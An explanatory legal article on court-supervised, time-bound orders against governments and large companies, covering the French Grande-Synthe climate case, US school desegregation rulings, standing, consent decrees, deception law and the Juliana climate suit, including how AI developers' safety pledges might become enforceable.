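# Court-Supervised, Time-Bound Orders Against Governments, Large Companies and AI Developers

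## What a supervised, time-bound court order is

A supervised, time-bound court order requires a government or large institution to do something by a set date, and the court keeps the case open to make sure that happens. Judges have made such orders against school boards, prisons, mental hospitals and national governments.

In a French climate case, for example, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the Prime Minister on 10 May 2023 to take further measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions before 30 June 2024. The government also had to send the court proof of those measures, with enough detail to judge their effect, by 31 December 2023 and again by the end of June 2024. These dates come from the court's *Municipality of Grande-Synthe and others* (2025), the ruling that closed the case.

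### Orders, and how they differ from damages

Damages are money that a defendant pays for harm already done. The court's role usually ends once it has set the sum. *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (Chayes, 1976) treats this as the traditional model of a lawsuit, in which two private parties dispute past events and the case ends when the judge decides whether one must pay the other.

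An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, backed by penalties for disobedience. A company that risks only damages can treat them as a business cost and carry on. It cannot lawfully do that under an injunction, which Chayes thought a much greater constraint than the threat of future liability. Even a mistaken injunction binds the defendant. While the order remains in force, either side can return to court to enforce it, or to change it when circumstances change.

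A declaration is a milder ruling that states what the law requires without ordering anyone to act. A ministry that ignores a declaration may be breaking the underlying law, but it is not disobeying an order, so the claimant must return to court for an order before any penalty is possible.

A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, so anyone bound by it who breaks it disobeys the court. The Century Freeway in Los Angeles was built under one. According to *Judge Harry Pregerson's Quest for Justice for All* (Johnson, 2022), the decree secured affordable housing for the residents whom the road displaced and fair access to well-paid construction jobs.

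A structural injunction requires an institution to change how it operates, under continuing court supervision. Chayes explained the need for it with the case of a mental patient who has a right to treatment but isn't getting any. Ordering the hospital superintendent to "cease to deny" treatment does little good; someone has to work out what staff and care the hospital must provide. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, quoted in Easton's *The Dual Role of the Structural Injunction*, stressed that such an order displaces much of the defendants' discretion and has a long aftermath that includes "judicial wheedling, spasmodic negotiation, and bureaucratic resistance."

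A mandamus is an order that commands a public body to perform its duty. Indian courts developed a version called continuing mandamus, in which the court keeps the case open and issues further orders until the body has done so. It overlaps heavily with the structural injunction, but the Indian term describes how the court runs the case, while "structural injunction" describes what the order demands. The French climate order looks more like continuing mandamus, because the Conseil d'État issued a second order when the first fell short and never told any ministry how to reorganise itself.

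### The life of an order

An order of this kind needs a legal duty to enforce and a claimant to bring the case. In France, the Energy Code set a target of cutting emissions by 40% between 1990 and 2030, and a European regulation required a 37% cut from 2005 levels by 2030. The claimant was the mayor of Grande-Synthe, a coastal suburb of Dunkirk, who went to court in 2019 because he said the town was in danger of being submerged, according to RTÉ's *Top court orders French govt to take more climate steps*.

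The order followed on 1 July 2021. The Conseil d'État struck down the government's refusal to do more and told the Prime Minister to take all useful measures before 31 March 2022. After that deadline passed, the municipality returned to court, joined by the City of Paris and four associations. In May 2023 the court agreed that the government had not done enough. There was still "no credible guarantee" that emissions would follow the required path, according to *Greenhouse gas emissions*, the court's public statement on the ruling. The court therefore issued the second order, which set a new deadline and required reports.

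Supervision in this case was mostly done in writing. On 27 December 2023, four days before the first report was due, the official responsible for enforcement at the court wrote to the ministry asking it to justify what it had done. The ministry replied on 30 and 31 December, and again on 29 June and 8 July 2024, with the last reply coming after the deadline. Court staff then wrote an assessment, which went to both sides in November 2024. The judges held an oral hearing in July 2025, and the High Council on Climate, an expert body, took part.

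If the case gets that far, the next stage is a sanction. The claimants asked for a periodic penalty, a sum owed for each day or other period of disobedience. The court refused one in 2023. In March 2025 three of the associations tried again, proposing €75 million for every six months of delay. The court refused that too, because by then it had decided to end its supervision of the government.

Supervision ended on 24 October 2025, when the Conseil d'État ruled that the government had fully carried out both orders. The court relied partly on a forecast and considered only the duty in force in July 2021. Recent emissions were below the indicative ceilings, at 376 million tonnes in 2023 against 400 million, and an estimated 369 million in 2024 against 384 million. For 2030, the government projected emissions 39.5% below 1990 levels, slightly short of the target. The court's test was whether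 the target was "reasonably attainable", and it reasoned that measures adopted after the projection's cut-off date would close the gap. The European Union had meanwhile raised France's target from 37% to 47.5%, but the court did not consider the higher figure because it was not part of the 2021 duty, and enforcing it would require a new case.

### Two meanings of "time-bound"

A court order can set a date by which the defendant must act, a date on which the order itself expires, or both. The two dates are easy to confuse.

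The French order had a deadline but no expiry date. The government's obligation continued after 30 June 2024, and the case went on for almost sixteen more months until the court was satisfied. An order forbidding a company to share certain data for five years would expire without requiring the company to complete anything. Supervision can also have its own time limit. In the Atlanta school case that Chayes discusses, for three years the parties had to take their disagreements to a committee of Black and white members before bringing them to the judge. That limit applied to the committee's role in screening disputes, not to the duty to desegregate.

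The choice affects whether a defendant can gain by delaying. If an order expires on a fixed date, a defendant can stall and hope to outlast it. If it ends only when the court finds the work done, delay just prolongs the supervision, but that supervision may last for decades.

### Why powerful defendants are a special problem

If a judge orders a man to take down a fence and he refuses, someone else can take it down and bill him. Nobody can take over a national climate policy or a school system in this way. The closest a court can come is to appoint a receiver, who runs all or part of an institution in place of its managers. Joyce's *Climate Injunctions* recounts how judges have done this to schools, but a receiver still has to work through the institution's own staff.

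The court also depends on the defendant for information. According to Chayes, judges often ask defendants to help draft the decree that will bind them, because the defendants may be the only people with both the technical background and detailed knowledge of the institution. The French judges could check the government's account against outside emissions figures and the High Council's views, which many courts could not do, but the 2030 projection still came from the government.

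Large organisations can also comply poorly with an order. Easton notes that administrators keep some discretion under almost any law and can water down an instruction or quietly ignore it. He concludes from past decrees that detailed instructions work fairly well for producing particular reforms but poorly for getting officials to accept the institution's purpose. In his account, damages tend to do the opposite, forcing an institution to clarify its purpose without ensuring particular reforms. Chayes saw negotiation as a partial answer, because a defendant that has helped to shape a decree has less reason to comply only superficially.

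Then there is force, of which courts have little. The usual threat in common-law countries is contempt, a finding of disobedience that carries sanctions such as fines. Against a government, fines have an obvious weakness. The €75 million that the French associations asked for would have gone to five public bodies, among them the national housing agency and the biodiversity agency, so the state would largely have been paying itself. (It might still have hurt the ministry that had to find the money.)

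A court therefore relies on the defendant's willingness to cooperate. Joyce studied four structural injunctions against US federal agencies and concluded that the successful ones kept to a single agency or programme and relied on its cooperation. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and cooperative agencies may simply have been easier to reform. But the finding fits what one would expect, since a court cannot do the work itself.

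### From *Brown II* to Chayes

The modern American practice grew out of school desegregation. In May 1954 the US Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, but it put off deciding on a remedy for another year. Lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, proposed ordering desegregation "forthwith". Chief Justice Earl Warren preferred Justice Felix Frankfurter's suggestion, "with all deliberate speed", according to the Library of Congress' *With All Deliberate Speed*, which draws on the justices' papers. This departed from usual practice, since a court that finds state officials violating the Constitution ordinarily just orders them to stop, as Karst observes in *All Deliberate Speed*.

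In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1955), known as *Brown II*, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the school desegregation cases back to the lower courts. Those courts were to require "a prompt and reasonable start" and to see that schools admitted the children "with all deliberate speed". A school board that wanted more time had to prove that it needed it, and judges could consider buildings, buses, staffing and district lines. The lower courts were to keep the cases open throughout the transition, but *Brown II* set no deadline for completing it.

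Nine years later, at the end of the 1963–64 school year, only 34,109 Black pupils in the 11 former Confederate states, or 1.2% of the Black pupils there, were in classes with white pupils, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding body. DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, attributes the delay to the vagueness of the phrase. Vagueness surely contributed, but Virginia, for one, passed statutes to resist the ruling, and a calendar date would not have removed them. It is also unclear whether the Court could have agreed on a date. Karst credits Warren's unanimous decision in 1954 to the assurance that enforcement would be gradual.

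New Kent County, Virginia, is an example of the delay. The rural county had two schools, one for its 740 Black pupils and one for its 550 white pupils. Families of both races lived all over the county, and 21 buses ran overlapping routes to keep the children apart. The school board did nothing until August 1965, five months after Black families sued, when it acted to stay eligible for federal money. Its plan let pupils choose their school. After three years, no white child had chosen the Black school, and 85% of the Black pupils were still in it.

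In *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the school board's free-choice plan because it had failed to end the dual system when other methods, such as zoning, looked quicker, and because it put the board's burden on parents. The Court did not outlaw free choice as such. From then on, a board had to offer a plan that "promises realistically to work *now*", and the trial court had to keep the case until state-imposed segregation was completely gone.

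*Green* set no calendar date either, but it changed the test from whether a board was making an honest start to whether its plan was working, and it tied the end of supervision to a result. Some of the desegregation of those years cannot be credited to the ruling, because the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had already found a substantial rise in the share of Black children attending desegregated Southern schools in 1966–67.

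Judges soon applied the same methods to prisons and mental hospitals, and Chayes, a Harvard law professor, called this development public law litigation. In these cases, he argued, the dispute is about how a public policy operates, many people outside the courtroom have a stake in the result, and the facts that matter are mostly predictions. The central element is the decree, which the parties largely negotiate and which deepens the court's involvement in the dispute, whereas an ordinary judgment would end it. The judge becomes a "policy planner and manager". *Beyond the Hero Judge* (Schlanger, 1999) reports a count that places his article sixth or seventh among the most cited in any law journal.

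Chayes called his article a set of preliminary hypotheses with little more than impressionistic support. His main statistic was crude: the share of federal district court filings that depended on federal law or had the United States as a party, which rose from 53% in 1940 to 72% in 1974. He also denied that the tools were new. Federal judges working through receivers had reorganised more than 1,000 railroads between 1870 and 1933.

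He expected this kind of case to keep growing in importance. According to Joyce, the Supreme Court had by then begun to narrow it, and in 1996 Congress passed a statute that made orders against prisons harder to get and easier to end. The practice shrank but continued. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to reduce prison crowding.

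## How a promise becomes a duty that a court can enforce

A judge can order a defendant to keep a promise only if someone with the right to sue shows that the law already requires what was promised. In the United States, that requirement may come from the Constitution, a statute, a contract, an organisation's charter or the law against deceiving the public. The source strongly affects who can sue and what the judge can order.

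### Standing

Standing is a person's or body's right to bring a particular case. A private claimant in a US federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused, and that a court order would probably relieve. Someone who only shares the general public's interest in seeing the law obeyed has no such injury.

A claimant who wants an injunction must also show that future harm is likely. Police officers in Los Angeles choked Adolph Lyons unconscious after a traffic stop, and he asked for an order against such chokeholds. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not the injunction, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Joyce counts this ruling among those that reduced structural litigation by limiting who could bring it.

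Agencies and state attorneys general can sue more easily, because legislatures authorise them to act for the public without first finding an injured person. State courts set their own standing rules, and some hear claimants whom a federal court would turn away.

### Constitutional rights

When a government violates people's constitutional rights, they can sue the responsible officials. Suits against state and local officials usually rely on section 1983, a federal civil rights statute. Plaintiffs must prove the violation and, to get an injunction, that it is continuing or likely to recur. If they do, the judge can order remedies as extensive as a structural injunction.

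The right itself is usually abstract, and judges add details to make compliance easier to check. Joyce mentions observers who wondered how the Constitution could require showers at 110°F. That temperature is one such detail, not a requirement of the Constitution itself.

With few exceptions, the US Constitution restrains only governments. A private company that abandons a safety pledge violates nobody's constitutional rights.

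### Statutes, with and without a date

A duty is easiest to enforce when the legislature has set a deadline for it. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its national air quality standards every five years. If it misses the deadline, "any person" may sue, according to govinfo's *Citizen suits*, the official text of the Act's enforcement section. The plaintiff still needs standing, but an environmental group can usually find a member who breathes the air in question. The group must give the EPA 60 days' notice before suing, and then has to prove little more than that the EPA missed the deadline. If the group wins, the court sets a new deadline for the review but leaves the standard itself to the EPA.

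This works only where the EPA has no discretion to refuse. A Justice Department brief defending the agency cites rulings that require the duty to be "clear-cut". When three environmental groups sued to demand new ozone regulations, the Ninth Circuit found no clear-cut duty to issue them and upheld the dismissal of the suit (FindLaw). Claimants can also sue over unreasonable delay where the Act sets no date, but they must give 180 days' notice first (Justia).

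Other federal agencies are subject to a more general law, the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading decision on those words is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Conservation groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. A statute required the Bureau to manage that land so that it stayed suitable for protection.

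The Court ruled unanimously against the groups. A court can compel only a discrete act, such as issuing a rule or deciding an application, and only if the law requires that act. Congress had set an objective for the Utah land and left the Bureau to choose the means, so there was no discrete act to compel. Even when Congress requires a particular act by a deadline, a court cannot dictate its content. Justice Antonin Scalia's example was a 1996 statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to issue certain regulations. A judge could have ordered the FCC to issue them promptly but could not have decided what they would say.

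Scalia reasoned that a judge who ordered general compliance with a broad statute would also have to decide when the agency had complied, and would end up involved in running the agency day to day. He imagined a lawsuit over the government's duty to run a New Orleans park in a way that preserves knowledge of the history of jazz. The French climate order of 2021 would probably fail his test because it named no particular measure.

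The groups had also relied on the Bureau's own promises, including a statement in a land-use plan that one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Court refused to treat this as a binding commitment, because the money might not arrive and other work might prove more pressing. A court can stop the Bureau from acting against its plan, but it ordinarily can't make the Bureau carry the plan out. Scalia allowed that a court might enforce a plan with clear language of commitment. He also predicted that if courts generally enforced these plans, the Bureau would make them much vaguer. He offered no evidence, but the incentive is easy to see, and it would apply to anyone who publishes promises voluntarily.

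Where Congress requires an act but sets no date, the claimant has to prove unreasonable delay. Federal courts usually start from six factors, known as the TRAC factors, that Judge Harry Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, drew out of earlier cases:

1. A "rule of reason" governs the time an agency takes.
2. If Congress gave a timetable or another sign of the speed it expected, that helps to define what is reasonable.
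3. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court considers what speeding up this task would do to the agency's other work of equal or higher priority.
5. The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court need not find that the agency acted in bad faith.

Edwards called the standard "hardly ironclad". The claimants in the case before him wanted the FCC to decide two questions about whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. The FCC had taken no action on one of them for almost five years after public comments closed. Once it was in court, it promised decisions by 30 November 1984 and 28 June 1985. The judges therefore never ruled on whether the delay was unreasonable, but they kept the case open until the agency acted.

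The fourth factor can defeat an otherwise sympathetic claim. The Mashpee, a Native American community in Massachusetts, sued over the Bureau of Indian Affairs' delay in handling their petition for federal recognition. In August 2001 ten petitions were awaiting active consideration, and auditors thought clearing them could take 15 years. A trial judge ordered the Bureau to take up the Mashpee petition immediately. Moving one petitioner to the front of the queue delays the others, and the D.C. Circuit (2003) set the order aside because the judge had given too little weight to competing priorities.

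An agency has a weaker excuse for delay when it is ignoring a court. In May 2002 the D.C. Circuit told the FCC to find a legal basis for certain telephone payment rules and left the rules in force meanwhile. Core Communications, a company harmed by the rules, asked for a deadline. The court dismissed the request in 2005 but let the company return if there was significant further delay. Three years later the FCC still had no justification. The D.C. Circuit (2008) then gave it until 5 November of that year to justify the rules, which would otherwise lapse.

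### Contracts and public pledges

A contract is enforceable because each side gives something in exchange. The party who sues must prove an agreement, terms definite enough for a judge to apply, and a breach. Money is the usual remedy. A judge will order performance only where money would be inadequate, and may still refuse if the order would need long supervision.

A bare public pledge usually fails at the first step. When a company announces on its website that it will test its products for some danger, the public gives nothing in return. The wording is also often loose, and the company usually keeps the right to change its policy.

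Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract between other people, as third-party beneficiaries. They must show that the parties intended to give them enforceable rights, because benefiting from the contract isn't enough. Courts are strict about this when one party is a government, since nearly every government contract benefits somebody. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had promised the federal government to cap the prices they charged certain clinics. The county ran such clinics and sued the manufacturers for overcharging. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the agreements only repeated duties from a statute, and Congress had left enforcement of that statute to the federal government.

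Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without any exchange. The claimant must show that they acted on a clear promise in a way the promisor should have expected, and that injustice would follow if the court did not enforce it. The court can limit the remedy to what the claimant lost by relying on the promise.

In 1993, General Motors decided to move work from its Willow Run plant in Michigan to Texas, although it had spoken of continued jobs at the plant when it asked Ypsilanti Township for tax relief. A trial judge ordered the company to keep production there. The state's court of appeals reversed that order the same year, holding that the company had only expressed the hopes businesses usually express when they want a tax break. The township had at least given something up. Members of the public who only felt reassured by a pledge would struggle to show reliance, because they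 have done nothing differently as a result.

### Settlements and consent decrees

A lawsuit often ends in a settlement, which is a contract. Whether the settlement is also a court order depends on the wording of the judge's order. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), an insurance agent and an insurer settled a lawsuit in a federal judge's chambers. The judge then dismissed the case in an order that didn't mention the settlement. When the two sides later disagreed about the return of some files, the insurer went back to the same judge, who enforced the settlement.

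The Supreme Court unanimously held that he had no power to do so. Breaking a settlement creates a new contract dispute, which belongs in state court unless there is a separate ground for federal jurisdiction. The parties could have avoided this by having the judge write the settlement's terms into the dismissal order or expressly keep jurisdiction over the settlement.

Lower courts have applied the rule strictly. The Second Circuit held that a judge who signed a 1985 settlement with the United States more than three weeks after dismissing the case had acted too late to preserve the court's power. An article on the website of the Northern District of Illinois warns lawyers in the Seventh Circuit that merely stating that the judge retains jurisdiction may not work if the order dismisses the case with prejudice (permanently).

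A consent decree avoids the problem because it is itself a court order, but its wording matters a great deal. In 1996 the Los Angeles transport authority settled a discrimination suit by agreeing to reduce crowding on its buses in stages, starting with a limit of 1.35 passengers per seat by the end of 1997. It missed that target on 75 of the 79 lines measured, then argued that it had promised only its best efforts. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2001 because the decree contained exact numbers and dates (Prison Legal News, *Consent Decree Requires More Than Best Efforts*). With one judge dissenting, the court upheld an order to obtain 248 more buses.

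States raise a further difficulty because the Eleventh Amendment generally bars private claimants from suing a state in federal court without its consent. Claimants can sue state officials to make them obey federal law in future, but not to collect damages for the past. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004) dealt with a consent decree from such a suit. Mothers in Texas had complained that the state wasn't giving children the check-ups and treatment required by Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people. Texas officials settled in 1996 and agreed to a decree of about 80 pages. While the statute required screening only in general terms, the decree required toll-free telephone lines whose staff would give families the names and numbers of suitable doctors.

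Two years later the mothers alleged that the officials had broken the decree. The officials argued that a federal court could enforce it only where they had also broken the Medicaid statute. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote, "Federal courts are not reduced to approving consent decrees and hoping for compliance." The officials had chosen the decree as their way of carrying out a federal law, so the mothers could ask a court to enforce it.

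A consent decree can therefore bind a government to details that no court could have ordered under *Norton*. That makes it valuable to claimants, and 19 state attorneys general objected because officials who settle can bind their successors. Kennedy accepted that this concern was legitimate but answered that a state can ask the court to modify the decree when circumstances change.

### Charters and charitable purposes

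Shareholders can ask a court to stop a company from acting outside the purpose stated in its charter, the company's founding document, but most charters allow any lawful business, which leaves little to enforce. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, the public has no right to sue over that balance, and generally only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. Those shareholders would have to show that the directors failed to balance the two properly, which is hard if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest.

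Charities have no shareholders, so the state attorney general enforces their purposes. The attorney general must prove that the directors have misused the charity's assets or are about to. A court can then block a sale, recover money or remove directors. Donors and the people a charity serves usually lack standing to sue. An attorney general may bargain for written commitments instead of suing, as California's did with OpenAI in 2025.

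### Statements that become deceptive

A pledge that isn't an enforceable contract may still be deceptive. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Private citizens can't sue under section 5, but states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce and which often let consumers sue, usually only if they have lost money.

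Deception law requires a company's words to match its conduct, and the company can usually choose which of the two to change. A company that makes a promise honestly and later changes its mind has not obviously deceived anybody. The case against it is stronger if it never meant to keep the promise, or if it abandons the practice but leaves the promise on its website, which gives customers a false account of what it does now. The company can fix the second problem for the future by editing the page.

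The FTC also has to show that the promise mattered to consumers. A promise such as "We do not sell your data" affects what people sign up for, but a commitment about a rare catastrophe, deep inside a technical policy, may never have influenced a purchase. General claims to care about safety are too vague to be legally deceptive.

If the FTC wins or settles, its order can forbid the false claim and also require a compliance programme and outside assessments, often for 20 years. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties. The FTC's long supervision of Facebook began with privacy promises that the agency called deceptive.

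### Whom an injunction may protect

Claimants who prove a duty and a breach can't necessarily get an order that protects everyone else. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) concerned an executive order directing federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States. Three trial courts had blocked the policy for everyone in the country. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that such "universal injunctions" probably exceed the powers that Congress gave the federal courts in 1789. A court may give each claimant with standing no more than complete relief. A pregnant claimant could get an order protecting her own child, but extending it to other people's children would not make her relief more complete.

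The majority asked whether English courts offered anything comparable when the United States was founded. The challengers, and later the dissenters, pointed to the bill of peace, an old form of group lawsuit. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied that a bill of peace covered a small, cohesive group and bound every member, win or lose. She saw the class action as its modern descendant. In a class action, a few people sue for a large group after satisfying a judge that they properly represent it.

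The ruling probably matters less for structural cases than for challenges to national policies. Many structural cases are class actions, and the Texas mothers in *Frew* represented more than a million children. Some relief also can't be limited to the plaintiffs. Cleaning the air for one resident of a city, for example, cleans it for the others, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an injunction may incidentally help people who are not parties to the case. The Court left the lower courts to decide how broad an order the states in the case needed, and it did not decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to strike down a federal regulation for everyone.

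### Four sample promises

If an Act of Congress says "The agency shall issue final rules on crash testing by 1 March," a court can enforce it. Issuing rules is a discrete act, the law requires it, and the date establishes whether the agency is late. A manufacturer or a road-safety group with an injured member could obtain an order requiring the agency to issue the rules, but not an order on how strict they should be.

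A court could not enforce a statement in a health department's strategy that "we will halve waiting times within five years, as funds allow." The statement describes a goal that depends on future budgets and would take thousands of separate decisions to reach. A claim based on it would fail for the same reasons as the claim over the Utah land-use plan.

A manufacturer's statement on its product page that "an independent laboratory tests every model before we sell it" is enforceable if no laboratory does so. The claim is specific, describes present practice, and is likely to matter to buyers. The FTC or a state attorney general could sue, and in many states so could customers who paid for the product because of the claim. However, the manufacturer might be able to comply by deleting the sentence instead of having its models tested.

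A court could not enforce a chief executive's promise at a conference that "we will stop development if our products become too dangerous." Nobody gave anything in return for the promise or can easily show that they relied on it, and a judge would have no way to measure "too dangerous". The same company could make the promise binding by settling a lawsuit with a consent decree that defined the danger, named the tests and set a date for each test.

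## Why courts hesitate to decide policy, and how some order results without choosing the means

A claimant can prove an injury, point to a plausible legal right and still lose because the judges think any useful remedy would require them to make policy. Lawyers call this a problem of justiciability, meaning whether a court may properly decide a dispute. Courts disagree about it. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that made the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by a quarter. Four weeks later a US appeals court held that it had no power to make the US government even plan for cuts.

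### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is separation of powers. Legislatures make law, executives carry it out, and courts decide disputes about what the law requires. A judge who sets a hospital's staffing levels takes over the executive's work, and will later have to rule impartially on complaints about her own decisions. In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), the US Supreme Court reversed an order about law libraries in Arizona's prisons that even set their opening hours and the librarians' qualifications. Justice Scalia called the order "inordinately—indeed, wildly—intrusive", as Joyce recounts.

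Defenders of such orders reply that stopping breaches of the constitution is also a court's job, and that officials have no discretion to continue a breach. Scalia partly agreed, accepting in the same opinion that the roles of judge and administrator may "briefly and partially coincide" when a court has to change an institution to stop it from harming people.

Under the political question doctrine, American courts also refuse to decide some constitutional disputes at all. The Supreme Court listed the signs of such a dispute in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). The two most important are that the Constitution gives the issue to another branch, as it gives impeachment trials to the Senate, and that judges have no workable standard for deciding it. A third is that the court would first have to make a policy choice unsuited to judges. The others concern respect for the other branches, the need to stand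 by a political decision already made, and the embarrassment of different branches giving different answers. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court applied the doctrine to partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. It found no precise test for how much was too much, though it did not deny that extreme gerrymandering could violate the Constitution.

The doctrine is narrower than its name suggests. In *Baker*, the Court let voters challenge Tennessee's electoral districts, which the legislature had not redrawn since 1901. It stressed that the doctrine covers "political questions", not "political cases", so courts don't lose the power to decide a dispute just because politicians care about it.

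Court orders also raise a worry about democratic legitimacy. Money spent obeying an order comes out of some other budget, and voters who dislike the result can't remove a federal judge, who serves for life. The usual reply is that constitutional rights exist to protect people from majorities, and that prisoners and children often cannot vote. The official the judge overrules may be unelected too. Easton points out that legislatures give agencies broad powers and then often avoid reviewing them closely, because doing so could lose them votes. These replies are persuasive when a case concerns an abused prisoner, but less so when it concerns a national policy on which most of the people affected can vote.

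Judges also lack expertise, and they see mainly the evidence the parties choose to bring. The political scientist Donald Horowitz, whom Easton quotes, argued in 1977 that "courts have very limited ability to monitor and control unintended consequences". Courts can hear expert witnesses or appoint a special master to find facts and recommend orders. But a better answer to this objection may be to compare the judge with the administrator in charge. Judge Frank Johnson, who issued detailed orders for Alabama's mental hospitals and prisons, defended them as a response to "total default by the state".

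### Fuller's web

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, had an objection that would hold even if judges were experts. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published in 1978, he argued that courts are distinctive because people take part in their decisions by presenting evidence and reasoned argument to a neutral judge. This works well for deciding whether one person owes another money, but badly for problems that Fuller called polycentric, in which every part of the answer depends on every other part.

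He compared such a problem to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying who should get which. Whether one museum should have the Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne and every other painting, so no argument about a single painting can settle the division. In public services, the other people affected by an order may not even know about the case. An order to shorten the wait for hip operations might take operating time from cancer patients who have no lawyer in court.

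Fuller expected a judge who took on such a problem to fail in one or more of three ways. The order might have unforeseen effects, leading people to ignore it or the judge to keep changing it. The judge might consult outsiders informally, which is a sensible way to manage a problem but is no longer a trial. Or the judge might redefine the problem as a simple two-sided dispute and so answer the wrong question.

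Fuller conceded that polycentricity is a matter of degree, since almost any ruling affects somebody outside the case, but he gave no measure of when a dispute has too much of it for a court to decide. The class actions, negotiated decrees and hearings for outside groups that Chayes described bring more of the affected people into the process. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose among the possible combinations.

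Fuller thought that managers and negotiators handle such choices better than judges do. If he was right, a court could state the result that the law requires and leave the means to the managers. In *Brown v. Plata*, for example, the judges told California to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of its prisons' designed capacity. The state could meet that limit by building prisons, transferring inmates or releasing them. It sent many offenders to county jails instead of state prisons, which shifted some of the strain to the counties. Side effects can still occur when the defendant chooses the means, but someone with authority over the whole system is then in charge of them.

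### *Juliana*: a plan without a number

In 2015, 21 young people, an environmental organisation and a representative of future generations sued the US government in Oregon. They said it had promoted fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger, and had violated a constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". They asked the court to declare the violation and to issue an injunction requiring the government to stop permitting and subsidising fossil fuels and to prepare a plan, subject to the court's approval, to phase out emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

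The Ninth Circuit dismissed *Juliana v. United States* in January 2020 by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Andrew Hurwitz (2020) accepted much of the plaintiffs' argument, including that one of them had left her home because of water scarcity, that another had repeatedly fled floods, and that about a quarter of the fossil fuel extracted in the United States came from federal land and waters. He was also willing to assume that the constitutional right they claimed existed.

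The plaintiffs failed on redressability, the part of standing that requires plaintiffs to show that a court order would help and that the court has the power to issue it. Hurwitz doubted that the order would help enough, because the plaintiffs' own experts said that ending the federal programmes would not stop carbon dioxide from accumulating. The experts called for transforming the whole energy system, from lighting to hydrogen-powered aircraft.

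Hurwitz relied mainly on the limits of the court's power, writing that "any plan is only as good as the court's power to enforce it". The plaintiffs had tried to answer the policy objection in advance by leaving the contents of the plan to the government. Hurwitz replied that a court would still have to decide whether the plan was good enough, which would itself involve policymaking. He added that Congress would have to act as well as the executive, and that the court's supervision would last for many decades. The plaintiffs proposed a target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but they could not explain how an order would achieve it except by requiring a plan. Hurwitz also cited *Rucho* for the need for a clear legal standard.

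Judge Josephine Staton (2020), dissenting in *Juliana v. United States*, compared the government to one that sees an asteroid coming and shuts down its only defences. She read the Constitution as forbidding the government to destroy the nation, but limited this principle to irreversible catastrophe so that it would not cover ordinary pollution. She argued that scientists could tell a court how much fossil fuel pollution would cause such a catastrophe, and that the plaintiffs so far needed only enough evidence to justify a trial on the amount. She thought courts could supervise the plan as they had supervised school desegregation and the reform of California's prisons, and she saw no exception for large, complicated cases.

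She also relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court accepted that slowing the growth of emissions was enough to give a state standing. Hurwitz distinguished that case because it concerned a procedural right, for which the test is looser. Staton answered that the test is looser only about whether the procedure would change the agency's decision, not about whether lower emissions would help. Lifson and Bustos (2020) agreed with her.

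She has the better argument on that point, but her answer on the standard is weaker. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air depends on every country's emissions, so a judge cannot use 350 parts per million to determine how much the United States must cut until somebody decides the American share.

Commentators were divided. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that precedent compelled the result. Joyce criticises the majority for overlooking the long history of broad injunctions but also thinks the plaintiffs asked for too much. He would aim an order at one programme, the Bureau of Land Management's leasing of land for fossil fuels. Hayes and Peltz (2020), in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit's Juliana Decision*, were relieved that the majority had relied on redressability, because a ruling that climate change was a political question would have barred every later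 constitutional claim about it in the Ninth Circuit's courts.

The plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. But Hurwitz had already written that a declaration alone would benefit them psychologically without relieving their injuries. The trial judge let the amended case continue, citing a newer Supreme Court decision. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss it, finding that the newer decision had not changed the law on orders about future conduct, according to University College Cork's summary. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 24 March 2025 (Justice Department, 2025), after almost ten years without a trial.

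### *Urgenda*: a number without a plan

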